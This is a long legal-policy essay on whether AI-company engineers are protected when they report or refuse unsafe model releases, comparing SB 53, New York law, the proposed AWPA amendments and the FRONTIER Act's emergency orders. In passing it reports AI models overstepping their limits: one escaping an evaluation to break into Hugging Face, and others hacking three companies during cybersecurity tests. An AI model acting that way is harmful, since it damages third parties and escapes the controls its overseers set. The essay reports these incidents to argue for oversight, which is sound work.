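Suppose the engineer reports the failed test to California's Attorney General on Monday, and on Tuesday her manager tells her again to release the model and she refuses. The company cannot legally punish her for the report. But unless a law protects the refusal, the company can dismiss her for refusing and argue that it would have dismissed anyone who ignored a direct order. SB 53 and the AWPA would not help her, because they protect reports and do not mention refusal.

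Her report does not suspend the order either. The Attorney General may need months to investigate, and her manager may want the release finished by evening. Until someone intervenes, she must carry it out, refuse at her own risk, or resign.

*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives, to keep releases on schedule, dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing. But there seems to be no public case of an AI developer punishing a worker who refused on safety grounds to test or release a model. Such refusals may be rare, managers may quietly give the work to someone else, or some workers may resign first, as Jacob Coxon did. The lack of public cases is therefore weak evidence about whether workers need protection.

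### When only the engineer thinks the system is unsafe

A refusal is hardest to defend when nobody else has found a danger. Lau and colleagues report that OpenAI said it had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards during the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in. If an employee had foreseen the escape and refused to run the evaluation, California would probably not have protected her, even though she was right, because she would have had to show that the evaluation would actually break a law. In New York she would have needed a reasonable belief in a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and a break-in at a few software companies may not be one.

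A drug industry case shows why courts hesitate to protect such refusals. Grace Pierce, a doctor, directed medical research at Ortho Pharmaceutical, which wanted to test a diarrhoea medicine for children and the elderly. The liquid contained a large amount of saccharin, which some scientists then suspected of causing cancer. Pierce refused to continue, Ortho took her off the project, and she resigned. In *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp.* (1980), the New Jersey Supreme Court accepted that an employer may not dismiss someone for refusing to violate a clear public policy, but ruled against her. It feared chaos if each researcher could decide, according to conscience, whether a project went ahead.

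The court also relied on the Food and Drug Administration's review of the planned trial. Ortho could not give the medicine to anyone before that review, so patients' safety did not depend on Pierce's refusal alone. No agency has to approve an AI model before release. The engineer's refusal is therefore more valuable than Pierce's, although the lack of review does not make her more likely to be right.

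### When the company's own test fails

The engineer's position is much stronger in the original example, where the test result exceeded the limit in the company's published framework. If the framework forbids the release, SB 53 makes the release unlawful, so section 1102.5(c) of the Labor Code should protect her refusal. LawAI also argues that breaching the framework is unlawful, but uses the point to show that any employee may report a breach. The protection for refusal follows from the wording of section 1102.5(c), which applies even though SB 53 puts the duty on the company, because it does not require the violation to be the employee's own.

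The argument depends on what the company has promised in its framework. It may have promised only that executives will review the test results before deciding whether to release a model. After that review, they can approve the release without breaching the framework, however bad the results were.

The company may also have changed the limit. SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish a materially modified framework and a justification for the change. It could therefore claim it raised the limit on the morning of the launch, before anyone outside the executive team had seen the new text. The engineer could reply that the law requires the company to comply with the framework it has published. No court seems to have decided who would be right, so she bears the risk of guessing wrong.

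She would have a stronger case for refusing if her manager asked her to record the failed test as a pass in the report that SB 53 requires with each new model. A deliberately false entry would breach SB 53's ban on materially false statements, so she could refuse to write it without having to prove that the release itself was forbidden.

A public promise to hold a model back gives workers weaker grounds for refusal than a framework does. According to Lau and colleagues, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on 25 September 2026 and announced three days later that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. An employee whose manager told her to carry on could have cited the announcement. In California, though, her refusal would have been legally protected only if the framework or some other law required the pause.

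### When an outside evaluator finds the danger

An outside evaluator's finding makes the engineer's belief more reasonable, which helps her in New York, but it does not make the release illegal in California. California is trying to make such findings more reliable. In September 2026 it enacted SB 813 and AB 1405, which Lau and colleagues describe as setting up systems to certify independent AI evaluators and register AI auditors. Later that month, the leaders of six technology companies signed an accord with President Trump that commits them to using external auditors. The accord is voluntary, so departing from it by ignoring an auditor would not in itself break the law.

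The FRONTIER Act, the pending House bill on catastrophic risk, would give some evaluators a direct way to report to the government. It would require the largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, to retain a licensed verification organisation. If that organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

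A referral would not itself stop a release, and the bill's section on emergency orders sets no deadline for the Secretary to respond. The engineer could have a licensed expert's finding that the model threatens dozens of lives and still have no right to refuse to launch it. The bill would protect the verification organisation from almost all lawsuits over harm from a model it had assessed, but lists no protection for an employee who acts on its findings.

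The organisation's own staff might also need to refuse, for example if a supervisor told an employee to soften an alarming conclusion to keep a client. The bill forbids material misrepresentations in these reports, so the employee would be refusing to take part in a violation of federal law.

### When the government orders a stop

Once the government has ordered a stop, the engineer no longer has to prove that the model is dangerous. In Pierce's case, the court noted that the outcome could have been very different if the regulator had rejected the trial and Ortho had insisted on it anyway.

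Section 8 of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create this kind of order for AI models that present an imminent catastrophic risk. An order could cover a model's development and internal use as well as its release. It would take effect when the developer received it, and a lawsuit would not automatically suspend it. Except on constitutional claims, courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, so a mistaken order would bind the company for a time.

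An order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone else who "with actual notice of the order, acts in concert or participation" with them. An engineer who knew about the order and released the model anyway would very likely violate it herself. Section 8 does not name employees, as the federal rule on court injunctions does, so a defence lawyer could argue that an employee is part of the developer and cannot act "in concert" with it. That argument would probably fail, because a company can act only through people.

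Anyone who violates an order that binds them could face a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation, and each further day would count as a new violation. A wilful violation could bring up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. The same criminal penalties apply to anyone who wilfully "directs, induces, or procures" a violation, which would include the engineer's manager.

Under Section 8, the engineer could go to prison for obeying her manager, but the section has no clause against retaliation, so she would have no federal protection if she refused. State law would often protect her. California, New York and Illinois protect refusals to break federal law, and even Texas might protect her because a wilful violation would be a crime. But Georgia's courts, for example, do not recognise a general public policy exception to employment at will, so an engineer there could be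 fired for refusing to commit a federal crime.

She would also need to know what the order forbids. It could apply only to certain users or allow deployment with specified safeguards. Unless it provided otherwise, it would cover modified versions of the model and any later model trained in substantial part on the original model's outputs. She could therefore have good grounds for refusing to train a successor, even one with a different name. But the order would not justify refusing to run safety tests that it permitted.

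The Secretary would have to publish final orders but not provisional ones, and section 8 does not require the developer to tell its staff about either. A provisional order can last 45 days, long enough for a company to give an engineer work without her knowing that the order forbids it. Congress could prevent this by requiring the developer to send the order to every employee whose work it affects.

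Reporting would work unusually well in this situation. The US Attorney General could seek a court order against someone who "is about to violate" an emergency order, without proving irreparable harm, so an engineer who called the Justice Department might stop a launch planned for the same day.

Anthropic's draft bill would let only federal judges in Washington, D.C., halt a model, and only at the Commerce Department's request, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*. Injunctions normally bind employees who know about them, so an engineer's duty to stop would be clearer than under section 8, but she might have to wait longer for a judge to act.

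Even without action by Congress, workers may be able to base a refusal on a government or court order. While the June export controls on two Anthropic models were in force, an employee told to restore public access to the models could have refused on the ground that this would break federal law. Lau and colleagues report that Florida is trying to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. If a court agrees, OpenAI's staff will be able to cite its order when they refuse to develop a model without those guardrails.

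The table shows how the engineer's protection would change with the source of the judgment.

| Who judged the system unsafe? | California section 1102.5(c) | New York section 740 | AWPA with the proposed amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer alone | Only if the release would break a law | If she reasonably believes the danger is substantial and specific | Not for danger alone |
| The company, by a test under its framework | If the release would actually breach the framework | If her belief in a violation or danger is reasonable | Uncertain, because the duty is the company's |
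| An outside evaluator | Only if the release would break a law | Probably, if the finding is specific and serious | Not for danger alone |
| The government, by an order under section 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes, if she knew about the order |

### The proposal to add refusal to the AWPA

In July 2026 Gitau and colleagues proposed amending the AWPA to protect refusals. A worker could refuse a directive that she "reasonably believes would require the covered individual to violate" a federal law, rule or regulation, or a state one related to AI, including SB 53.

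The reasonable-belief standard would improve on California's law. If the framework contained an exception that the engineer didn't know about, the amendment would still protect her refusal as long as her mistake was reasonable. The amendment would also cover independent contractors and would not require workers to complain before refusing.

Its wording has a serious flaw, though, because the directive must require *the worker herself* to violate the law, while SB 53 requires the *developer* to comply with its own framework. An employer could argue that an engineer who carries out a forbidden release has broken no law because she isn't the developer. Gitau and colleagues modelled the clause on the one for federal employees, whose duties often bind them personally, so it fits AI companies less well. Their summary describes the proposal more broadly, as covering directives that a worker reasonably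 believes would "require violating" the law. Congress could avoid the problem by protecting a worker who refuses to take part in an activity that she reasonably believes would violate the law, whoever owes the duty.

The amendment also does not cover dangers that break no law. Even if Congress also deleted the "failure to appropriately respond" wording, as Gitau and colleagues want, the engineer could warn the government that a lawful model might help someone build a weapon, but the company could still dismiss her for refusing to release it. The law for federal employees has the same limit, but the gap is larger in AI because there are fewer rules.

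Gitau and colleagues also propose a presumption that any punishment within 90 days of a protected act is retaliation, which an employer could rebut by proving another reason. If an engineer reports a system as unsafe on Monday and refuses to work on it on Tuesday, but only the report is protected, the company could rebut the presumption by proving that it punished the engineer for refusing.

When the law protects the refusal itself, a worker can usually prove the cause of her dismissal more easily than in a reporting case, because the employer may openly say that it dismissed her for disobeying. The dispute is then about whether her refusal met the statute's conditions, so small differences in their wording can decide the case.

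### Do other AI bills protect refusal?

No AI bill from 2025 or 2026 appears to copy the consumer product law's protection for refusing an "assigned task". The Great American AI Act draft protects lawful reports of federal violations, and the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan does not mention refusals. Fisher Phillips' *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework* (2026), written for employers, describes the draft's whistleblower protections as broad, but every protected act it describes is a disclosure. The defence bill amendment, which Sayidali and colleagues call nearly identical to the AWPA, probably doesn't protect refusal either.

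The conflict is sharper under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act than under section 8. An employee could go to prison for joining a prohibited project, but Sanders and Casar's summary of the Act lists no protection for refusing to join.

State bills have also focused on reporting. In 2025 the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning public safety protection from the risks of artificial intelligence systems* would have protected workers who disclosed, or threatened to disclose, certain information. This provision might have protected the engineer if she had told her manager that she would call the attorney general if he went ahead with the launch, but not if she had only refused to carry it out. Tech Policy Press' *Stopping AI Harm Starts With Protecting Whistleblowers* describes a similar focus in an Illinois bill, HB 3506.

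### What would a right to refuse achieve?

Workers who refuse to work on a system can delay its release without anyone else's help. Workers who report a problem depend on a manager, an official or a member of Congress to intervene, and each may decide too late. The delay matters most when a company plans to publish a model's weights, because it cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. Lau and colleagues report that in July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter saying that society might need "the option to buy time". The letter was about slowing AI development in general, but the same reasoning applies to a single launch.

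Even a very short delay could prevent harm. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. An employee who refused to start such a test until someone had checked the connection might have delayed it by an hour.

A second argument concerns complicity. The engineer may accept that she cannot stop the launch but still not want to carry it out herself. Reporting the danger does not excuse her from that work. She could resign, but she would lose her income and any unvested stock, and the company would lose someone who understood the danger. A foreign worker might also lose her right to stay in the country. Gitau and colleagues point out that the AWPA does not expressly protect immigration status.

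Protection would also make sign-offs more honest, because an approval is a weak safety check if the company can dismiss anyone who withholds it. In January 1986, Allan McDonald was the senior representative of the rocket manufacturer Morton Thiokol at the launch site of the space shuttle Challenger. The company's engineers feared that cold weather would stop the rubber seals in its boosters from working, but managers overruled them. NASA wanted written approval to launch, and McDonald refused to sign it.

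### Would the company just ask someone else?

McDonald's refusal did not stop the launch. A vice president, Joe Kilminster, signed the approval instead and faxed it from Utah. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. An AI company could replace an engineer who refused just as quickly, especially if the only task left is to press a button.

Refusal can still matter when a replacement is available. It can force a more senior person to take responsibility by name, and it shows that the company knew about the objection. McDonald's testimony helped the presidential commission learn that engineers had opposed the launch. Thiokol demoted him afterwards, then reversed the demotion under pressure from Congress and put him in charge of redesigning the boosters.

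The Canadian province of Ontario limits how employers can reassign work that someone has refused as unsafe. A worker there may refuse work that she has reason to believe endangers her or a colleague. If she still objects after the employer has investigated, an inspector decides. Until then, the employer may give the task to someone else only after telling that person about the refusal and the reasons for it. Under a similar rule, if an engineer refused to launch a model because it had failed a test, the AI company would have to tell the next engineer about that test before she decided whether to launch it.

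### Disagreement, delay and leverage

Experts disagree more about AI than they did in Pierce's case, where their disagreement troubled the court. Other researchers think Evan Hubinger's fear that AI could kill everyone is far-fetched. If the law protected every refusal based on sincere fear about the industry's direction, an employee could refuse almost any assignment. The law should not require a company to settle the debate over AI's dangers before asking someone to work.

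A narrower right to refuse could cover only a specific danger that a test or a qualified evaluator had found in the system concerned. The company could still give the task to an informed colleague who disagreed with the refusal, because the right would protect the worker from punishment without letting her block the work.

That answer is less convincing when only two or three people can do the work. A refusal on the eve of a launch could then be expensive. It might even make people less safe, for example if an engineer refuses to deploy an update because of one failed test, and the update also closes a security hole that attackers are using. Ontario limits the right to refuse for firefighters and hospital staff, among others, when a refusal would directly endanger someone else's life. An AI law could similarly exclude refusals that leave the public in greater danger. The expense of an ordinary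 delay is a weaker objection, particularly since OpenAI has shown that it can pause training of its most capable models when it chooses to.

Employees might also use refusal to bargain over things other than safety. In 2018, according to Bloomberg, a group of influential Google engineers refused to build a security feature that would have helped the company win sensitive military contracts, and Google postponed it. The engineers objected to military work and had not found the feature unsafe. An employer could reasonably fear that a broad safety clause would protect similar campaigns. A clause limited to illegal tasks and recorded safety findings would not have covered the Google engineers. Some workers would still time their refusals tactically, but a company can make this harder by resolving failed tests well before launch.

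### How should a refusal clause work?

A clause covering only illegal work would be easier for legislatures to pass and for courts to apply. It would protect the engineer when an emergency order or a clear framework rule forbids the release, which is also when punishing her is hardest to defend. But a company could reduce its employees' rights by writing a vaguer framework. A clause covering any danger that a worker reasonably perceives would avoid this problem but invite the disputes that the New Jersey court feared.

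Protecting two kinds of refusal seems to be the best compromise. A worker could refuse to take part in anything she reasonably believes is illegal. She could also temporarily refuse a lawful task if a recorded test or a qualified evaluator had found a substantial and specific danger to the public. A worker who correctly saw a danger that no one else had seen would not be protected if she refused a lawful task. She would still need protection for reporting the danger, and her report could prompt the test that gives her a right to refuse.

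Requiring notice before a refusal would be a small burden on workers. A short message with the test result and the reason for refusing gives the company a chance to correct a mistake and gives the worker evidence of her motive. The law should not require her to wait for a reply if the launch is imminent. It should also accept notice to someone other than her manager, because the manager may be the person breaking the rule.

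The company should be allowed to reassign the engineer temporarily at the same pay and rank, since this lets the project continue without forcing her to take part. But reassignment can also be a punishment, as Pierce thought hers was. If the company never gave the engineer important work again, a court should be able to treat that as retaliation.

Workers who refuse to break the law should be protected for as long as the task remains illegal, so a time limit makes sense only for lawful tasks. When the dispute is about danger, protection could end once a qualified person who did not give the order has examined the finding and answered it in writing. In the earlier example of faulty testing software, that might take a day. If a licensed evaluator had referred the model to the Secretary of Commerce, the engineer's protection could last until the Secretary decided, with a limit of perhaps 30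 days so that the engineer could not refuse indefinitely if the government failed to act.

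## What can a worker do after retaliation?

An engineer in California whose company punishes her for a protected report can already sue for damages and ask a judge to protect her job while the case runs. Under the AWPA, she could recover more money, including twice her lost pay, but she would have to start with a complaint to the Labor Department, probably within 90 days. Her largest loss may be unvested equity, and it is unclear under either law whether she can recover it.

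### The complaint to the Labor Department

Under section 3(b) of the AWPA, in the U.S. Senate text, a worker would first file a complaint with the Secretary of Labor. Most of the procedure comes from 49 U.S.C. 42121(b), part of the *Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century*, which protects airline employees. Congress combined almost the same provisions in the *Anti-Money Laundering Act* of 2020. OSHA, which investigates these complaints, has written a rule for that act, and the rule is the best guide to how OSHA would treat an AI worker.

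Suppose the company dismisses the engineer. Under OSHA's *Procedures for the Handling of Retaliation Complaints Under the Anti-Money Laundering Act* (2025), she could complain to the agency orally or in writing, in any language. She would need some evidence that her report contributed to the dismissal, or OSHA would have to close the case without investigating. Close timing between the report and the dismissal can be enough at this stage. The company could then respond in writing and present witness statements.

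The statute gives OSHA 60 days to investigate. If it finds reasonable cause to believe the company retaliated, it normally orders the company to take the worker back at once. Either side has 30 days to object and ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, who considers the case from the beginning. An objection suspends the rest of the order but not the reinstatement. OSHA can instead order the company to pay her while she stays away from work. An AI company that no longer trusts her with its model weights might prefer this, but it has no right to insist on it.

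A company might also defy the reinstatement order. The Labor Department believes federal courts can enforce such an order immediately, but some courts have disagreed in cases under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

After the hearing, the losing side can ask the department's review board to take the case, and the Secretary may review the board's decision. The last step is a federal appeals court. If the department has not issued a final decision within 180 days of the complaint, and the worker did not cause the delay in bad faith, she can start again in a federal district court, where either side can demand a jury. OSHA's position is that she loses this option once the department's decision is final, even if the decision came late. An OSHA dismissal becomes final if she does not object within 30 days, so a worker who wants a jury has to keep track of both the 30-day and 180-day periods.

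### Ninety days or six years?

The AWPA appears to give a worker years to sue, but its deadline can be read in two ways. She may not sue more than six years after the retaliation, or more than three years after she knew or should have known the important facts, and in no case after ten years. Gitau and colleagues read this as giving her until the later of the first two deadlines. An employer could argue that missing either one bars her claim, which would give an engineer who knew at once why she was dismissed only three years. The ten-year cap supports Gitau and colleagues' reading, because it would have no purpose if every claim expired within six years.

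A worker can sue under the AWPA only after filing a complaint with the Labor Department, and the procedure the AWPA borrows requires her to file that complaint within 90 days of the retaliation. The AWPA changes the borrowed rules on notification and relief, but not this deadline. OSHA applies the same 90-day limit to complaints under the Anti-Money Laundering Act, even though that act also has a six-year limit on suing.

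The engineer fired on 1 March would have until 30 May to file her complaint. If she spent the spring looking for work and first saw a lawyer in July, OSHA would probably dismiss the complaint as late. If she were still contesting that decision when the 180 days ran out, she could try to sue, but the company would ask the judge to throw out the lawsuit because the complaint it depended on was late. The six-year limit would therefore mainly help someone who had filed on time and then waited years for the department to decide.

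The 90-day deadline for filing a complaint with OSHA has only narrow exceptions. The 90 days begin when the worker learns of the decision to punish her, or reasonably should have learned of it, so a company cannot use up the time by keeping a dismissal secret. OSHA may also accept a late complaint if she sent it to the wrong agency within the 90 days. Not knowing about the deadline is generally no excuse.

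The long limits make more sense in the Dodd-Frank Act, which has the same limits but lets a worker sue without going to the Labor Department first. Gitau and colleagues' otherwise thorough list of amendments does not mention the 90-day deadline. Congress could extend it. The federal rail safety law uses the same procedure but allows 180 days, according to a Labor Department rule on GovInfo. Letting any worker go straight to court, as Gitau and colleagues propose for outside evaluators, would be better.

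### What each side has to prove

The engineer would have to show that her report was a *contributing factor* in her dismissal, even if it wasn't the main reason. The company would then lose unless it proved by "clear and convincing evidence", which OSHA describes as evidence that makes something highly probable or reasonably certain, that it would have dismissed her anyway. If the company says that she missed deadlines, a written warning from before her report would help its case, but criticism that first appeared in her file a week after the report would probably help hers.

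Courts disagree about what counts as a contributing factor. Trevor Murray, a research strategist at UBS, said the bank had fired him for complaining about pressure to slant his research. A jury awarded him $903,300 under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which uses the same burdens of proof. The trial judge had told jurors that his complaints were a contributing factor if they "tended to affect in any way" the decision to fire him.

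The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, threw out the verdict in 2022 because the jury instructions did not require a finding of retaliatory intent. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed in 2024, holding that Murray did not have to prove intent. A year later the Second Circuit threw out the verdict again. It objected to the word "tended" in the instructions, which could let a jury hold UBS liable just because whistleblowing often gets people fired. The court said the whistleblowing "must actually cause or help cause" the dismissal (Insurance Journal, 2025).

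According to the *Murray v UBS Securities Petition* (2025), eight other appeals courts use the broader definition. SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025) records that the Supreme Court declined in November 2025 to settle the disagreement, which would also affect claims under the AWPA. Suppose the engineer's manager admits that her report annoyed him but says he had already put her on a list of people to dismiss. A jury using the broader definition might find for her because such annoyance tends to affect decisions, but in New York she would have to prove that it affected the decision to dismiss her.

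### Can the company insist on arbitration?

Many employment contracts require disputes to go to a private arbitrator, without a jury and usually without publicity. The ban on waivers in section 3(c) of the AWPA mentions agreements that require arbitration or mediation "prior to seeking relief".

An employer might argue that those words forbid arbitration only as a compulsory first step, not as a replacement for the lawsuit. That result would be odd, because a worker loses more when arbitration replaces the lawsuit. But the Supreme Court enforces arbitration agreements unless Congress has clearly overridden them. In *CompuCredit Corp. v. Greenwood* (2012), it enforced one against consumers even though the statute they relied on barred any waiver of its protections. The AWPA is clearer than that statute because it mentions arbitration. The Anti-Money Laundering Act is clearer still, because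 it invalidates any advance agreement to arbitrate a dispute under its retaliation rules. Congress could copy that wording.

The engineer could still settle despite the ban on waivers. The borrowed procedure lets the parties end a case by agreement before the final order, but the Secretary of Labor has to join the agreement.

California workers have less protection from arbitration. Section 432.6 of the state's Labor Code forbids employers to require arbitration as a condition of employment, but a court has barred the state's Labor Commissioner from enforcing the section against agreements under the Federal Arbitration Act, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination*. SB 53 does not mention arbitration. An engineer who signed such an agreement would probably have to take her state claims to an arbitrator, who could apply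 the same burdens of proof.

### Suing in California

Section 1107.1 of the California Labor Code, added by SB 53, lets a covered employee sue without involving the federal government. In *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, Greenberg Traurig interprets the section as allowing damages for any harm, an injunction and attorney's fees. These remedies add to those under other state laws, so an employee who also reported a violation can bring a claim under section 1102.5 as well. She may complain to the Labor Commissioner within a year, but does not have to.

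The burdens of proof are the same as in the AWPA, but section 1107.1 contains a drafting error. It requires the employee to show that an activity "proscribed" by the section contributed to her punishment, when it must mean a protected activity. The same burdens apply to claims under section 1102.5. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025) notes that California's Supreme Court confirmed this in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022). Before that decision, some courts had required employees to prove that the employer's stated reason was a pretext, which is harder.

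SB 53's most useful remedy may be the injunction. A covered employee who has sued can ask a court for temporary relief, and she needs to show only reasonable cause to believe that the company violated the section. The judge must consider whether denying her relief would discourage her colleagues from speaking up. The order stays in force during an appeal, though the company can still discipline her for unrelated conduct. LawAI notes that employees who aren't covered can seek similar relief under the general statute if they report a violation of SB 53. Such an injunction would protect the engineer's job but would not stop the launch she had warned about.

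These cases are expensive, so it matters whether a worker can recover attorney's fees. Murray's legal bills came to $1.77 million, almost twice his verdict. A California judge can choose whether to award fees to an employee who wins, while the AWPA would require the award.

In California, an employer that violates section 1102.5 owes each affected employee a penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation. That is about ten minutes' income for even the smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer. LawAI doubts that the penalty would deter such a company, but says a lawsuit might. Because the penalty is written for violations of section 1102.5, a worker who reported a catastrophic risk that broke no law may not receive it. SB 53's much larger penalties do not apply to retaliation.

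### Does California presume retaliation?

SB 497, a 2023 California law, created the 90-day presumption of retaliation that Gitau and colleagues want to copy into the AWPA. The presumption covers only certain protected acts. In the enacted text, the California Legislature's *Protected employee conduct* (2023), it appears only in section 98.6, on employees' labour rights, and section 1197.5, on equal pay. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *SB 497* (2023), lists the same two sections. National Law Review's *New California Law Makes It Easier for Employees to Establish Retaliation Claims* also lists section 1102.5, but the enacted text does not include the presumption there.

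A worker who reports a violation can probably still use section 98.6 of the Labor Code. It forbids retaliation for conduct described in Chapter 5 of the relevant part of the code, and that chapter includes section 1102.5. The engineer could therefore add a claim under section 98.6, whether she reported the breach of the framework or refused to take part in it.

SB 53's whistleblower sections are in a separate Chapter 5.1 of the California Labor Code (see section 1107), so a covered employee who reports a catastrophic risk that breaks no law cannot rely on section 98.6's reference to Chapter 5. Her best argument is that section 98.6 also protects employees who exercise "any rights afforded them". The Department of Industrial Relations takes this to mean rights under the Labor Code, which would include the right to report under SB 53. A court could agree, but the department's own list of retaliation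 laws leaves out SB 53, so she would be unwise to count on the presumption.

### What is double back pay worth?

A worker who wins a claim under the AWPA would get her job back, twice her back pay with interest, and compensatory damages. The Act does not specify whether back pay includes equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for an Anthropic engineer at about $557,000 a year, 44% to 57% of it in equity.

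Suppose the engineer earns a salary of $300,000 and has just received $1.2 million in equity, which vests in four equal yearly instalments. The company then dismisses her. She wins her case and returns to work exactly two years after her dismissal, having missed $600,000 in salary and $600,000 in equity. The table shows her back pay, excluding interest, if the shares keep their value. In the second case, she spent the two years in another job that paid $200,000 a year and no equity. The law deducts those earnings from her back pay.

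| | Real loss | Double back pay, salary only | Double back pay, with equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other job | $1,200,000 | $1,200,000 | $2,400,000 |
| Another job at $200,000 a year | $800,000 | $400,000 | $1,600,000 |

If back pay covers only salary, doubling it just makes up for the lost equity in the first case, but in the second case she recovers half of what she lost. She would do worse if she never returned to the company, because she would also lose the $600,000 that had not yet vested.

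Gitau and colleagues think the bill probably allows a court to include unvested equity in back pay, but they call the case law thin and contested. In *Shah v. Skillz Inc.*, a California appeals court held that stock options are not "wages", but that decision concerned state law and does not settle what "back pay" means in a federal statute. OSHA's rule for the Anti-Money Laundering Act helps workers a little because, under it, back pay might include bonuses and an employer's contributions to a profit-sharing plan, though the rule does not mention shares.

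Their amendment would remove the doubt by adding equity to the back pay that the bill doubles, but the award could become very large at a fast-growing company. If the shares quadrupled in value, the engineer's doubled equity alone would be worth $4.8 million. A court would also have to choose a date on which to value shares that may not trade publicly. Congress could instead double only the salary and pay the lost equity at its actual value. If the share price did not change, she would receive $1.8 million under the amendment and $1 million under this alternative, both more than her loss. A court might reach the same result under the current text by awarding the equity as compensatory damages, but a worker deciding whether to report cannot know that it will.

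### Workers on visas

Many people at AI companies hold H-1B, O-1 or L-1 visas, which depend on an employer's sponsorship. A worker on one of these visas normally has up to 60 days after losing her job to find a new sponsor, change her status or leave. If the engineer were on an H-1B visa, the 60 days would end on 30 April, a month before the AWPA's deadline for filing a complaint. Even if OSHA finished its investigation on schedule, an order to reinstate her could arrive after she had left the country.

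The AWPA forbids discrimination "in any other manner" in the terms of employment, which could cover a company's refusal to renew a worker's visa petition because she made a report. But winning that argument years later would not let her stay in the country in the meantime. California law treats reporting an employee to the immigration authorities, or threatening to, as retaliation, but it cannot extend her visa.

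Gitau and colleagues propose that withdrawing or not renewing a visa petition in response to a protected act should count as retaliation. A worker who made a credible case, backed by documents, would receive permission to work and protection from removal for up to two years, renewable while her complaint was pending. They take the idea from the proposed POWER Act, under which temporary status would also begin when a worker files a complaint rather than when she wins.

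Some workers about to lose their jobs might file weak complaints to gain two more years. Requiring documents reduces this risk but does not remove it. The amendment also has to fit existing immigration rules, which require an employer to tell the authorities when an H-1B worker's job ends. The company might therefore argue that the law required the withdrawal, and the dispute would again be about why it had dismissed her.

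### Fines and quicker relief

The AWPA would require a company to compensate the worker but would not impose a fine. Gitau and colleagues point out that a $600,000 payout hardly matters to a company that spends $6 billion a year on stock compensation. They would let the Secretary of Labor fine an organisation up to 1% of its worldwide annual revenue for each violation, and an individual up to $10,000. A company with $5 billion in revenue could be fined up to $50 million per violation. A fine of that size would be hard to justify for a single demotion, so Congress would need to specify which factors should reduce it.

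They also propose that managers who wilfully retaliate face up to a year in prison, or up to five years if there was violence or the worker had disclosed a substantial and specific danger. Since such dangers are a main reason for the bill, the five-year maximum could apply in a large share of cases.

Gitau and colleagues make a stronger case for injunctions, although they understate what the bill already offers. They contrast injunctions with relief that comes only after the worker has won, but the procedure the bill borrows already allows preliminary reinstatement. An injunction would still help if OSHA were slow to order reinstatement or the company ignored the order. They would copy a California section that lets the Labor Commissioner ask a court for an injunction. SB 53 is a better model because it lets the employee ask for one herself.

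### How do Labor Department cases end?

OSHA rarely finds that an employer retaliated. The table gives the outcomes of its whistleblower cases, calculated from OSHA statistics by fiscal year.

| Outcome | All laws, 2023 | Sarbanes-Oxley, 2018–2023 | Anti-Money Laundering Act, 2021–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA found retaliation | 23 (0.6%) | 9 (1%) | 0 |
| The parties settled | 868 (24%) | 156 (19%) | 3 |
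| OSHA dismissed the complaint | 2,154 (59%) | 466 (58%) | 11 |
| The worker withdrew it | 562 (15%) | 83 (10%) | 7 |
| The worker moved to court | 42 (1%) | 89 (11%) | 0 |
| Total | 3,649 | 803 | 21 |

The Sarbanes-Oxley column is probably the best guide to the AWPA, because most of the cases under all laws concern ordinary workplace safety and very few workers have used the Anti-Money Laundering Act. About one in five workers who filed Sarbanes-Oxley complaints got a settlement or a finding in their favour. The figures do not include settlement amounts. A worker whose complaint is dismissed can still ask for a hearing.

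OSHA's outcome figures give only a minimum duration for some cases. A worker with a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint can move to court only after 180 days without a final decision, so at least 11% of Sarbanes-Oxley cases lasted about six months or more, three times the 60 days that the statute allows for an investigation. In May 2026, the latest year featured on OSHA's *Data and Statistics* page was still 2023.

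Delays may have grown since then. Conn Maciel Carey's *Proposed Changes to DOL's Administration of Whistleblower Protections* reports that the whistleblower programme's full-time staff fell from 145 in 2023 to 114 in 2025, while OSHA took on 3,352 new cases in 2025. That is about 29 new cases per staff member, up from 22 in 2023. The department's 2027 budget proposal would keep workplace safety complaints at OSHA and move complaints under the other laws, with 38 of the staff, to a new Office of Civil Rights. AWPA cases would presumably go there too if Congress passed the act.

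Going to court can take far longer. In November 2025, the Supreme Court declined to revive Murray's jury award, leaving him with no award despite his jury verdict and an earlier unanimous win in the same court. His lawyer said they had first tried the case eight years before, according to Claims Journal's *Supreme Court Declines Bid to Revive UBS Whistleblower’s Jury Award* (2025).

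## Do these protections lead people to report?

Offering rewards and making job loss less costly probably both lead more people to report fraud. There is weaker evidence that a ban on retaliation does so by itself. Evidence about AI companies comes mainly from interviews, small collections of cases and a survey without a published sample size. No count of reports made under SB 53 appears to be public yet.

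### Thirty known whistleblowers

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied people who had already spoken up. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from two lists of notable whistleblowers, one from Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, an American non-profit. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. They typically spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, using interviews, news reports and academic work.

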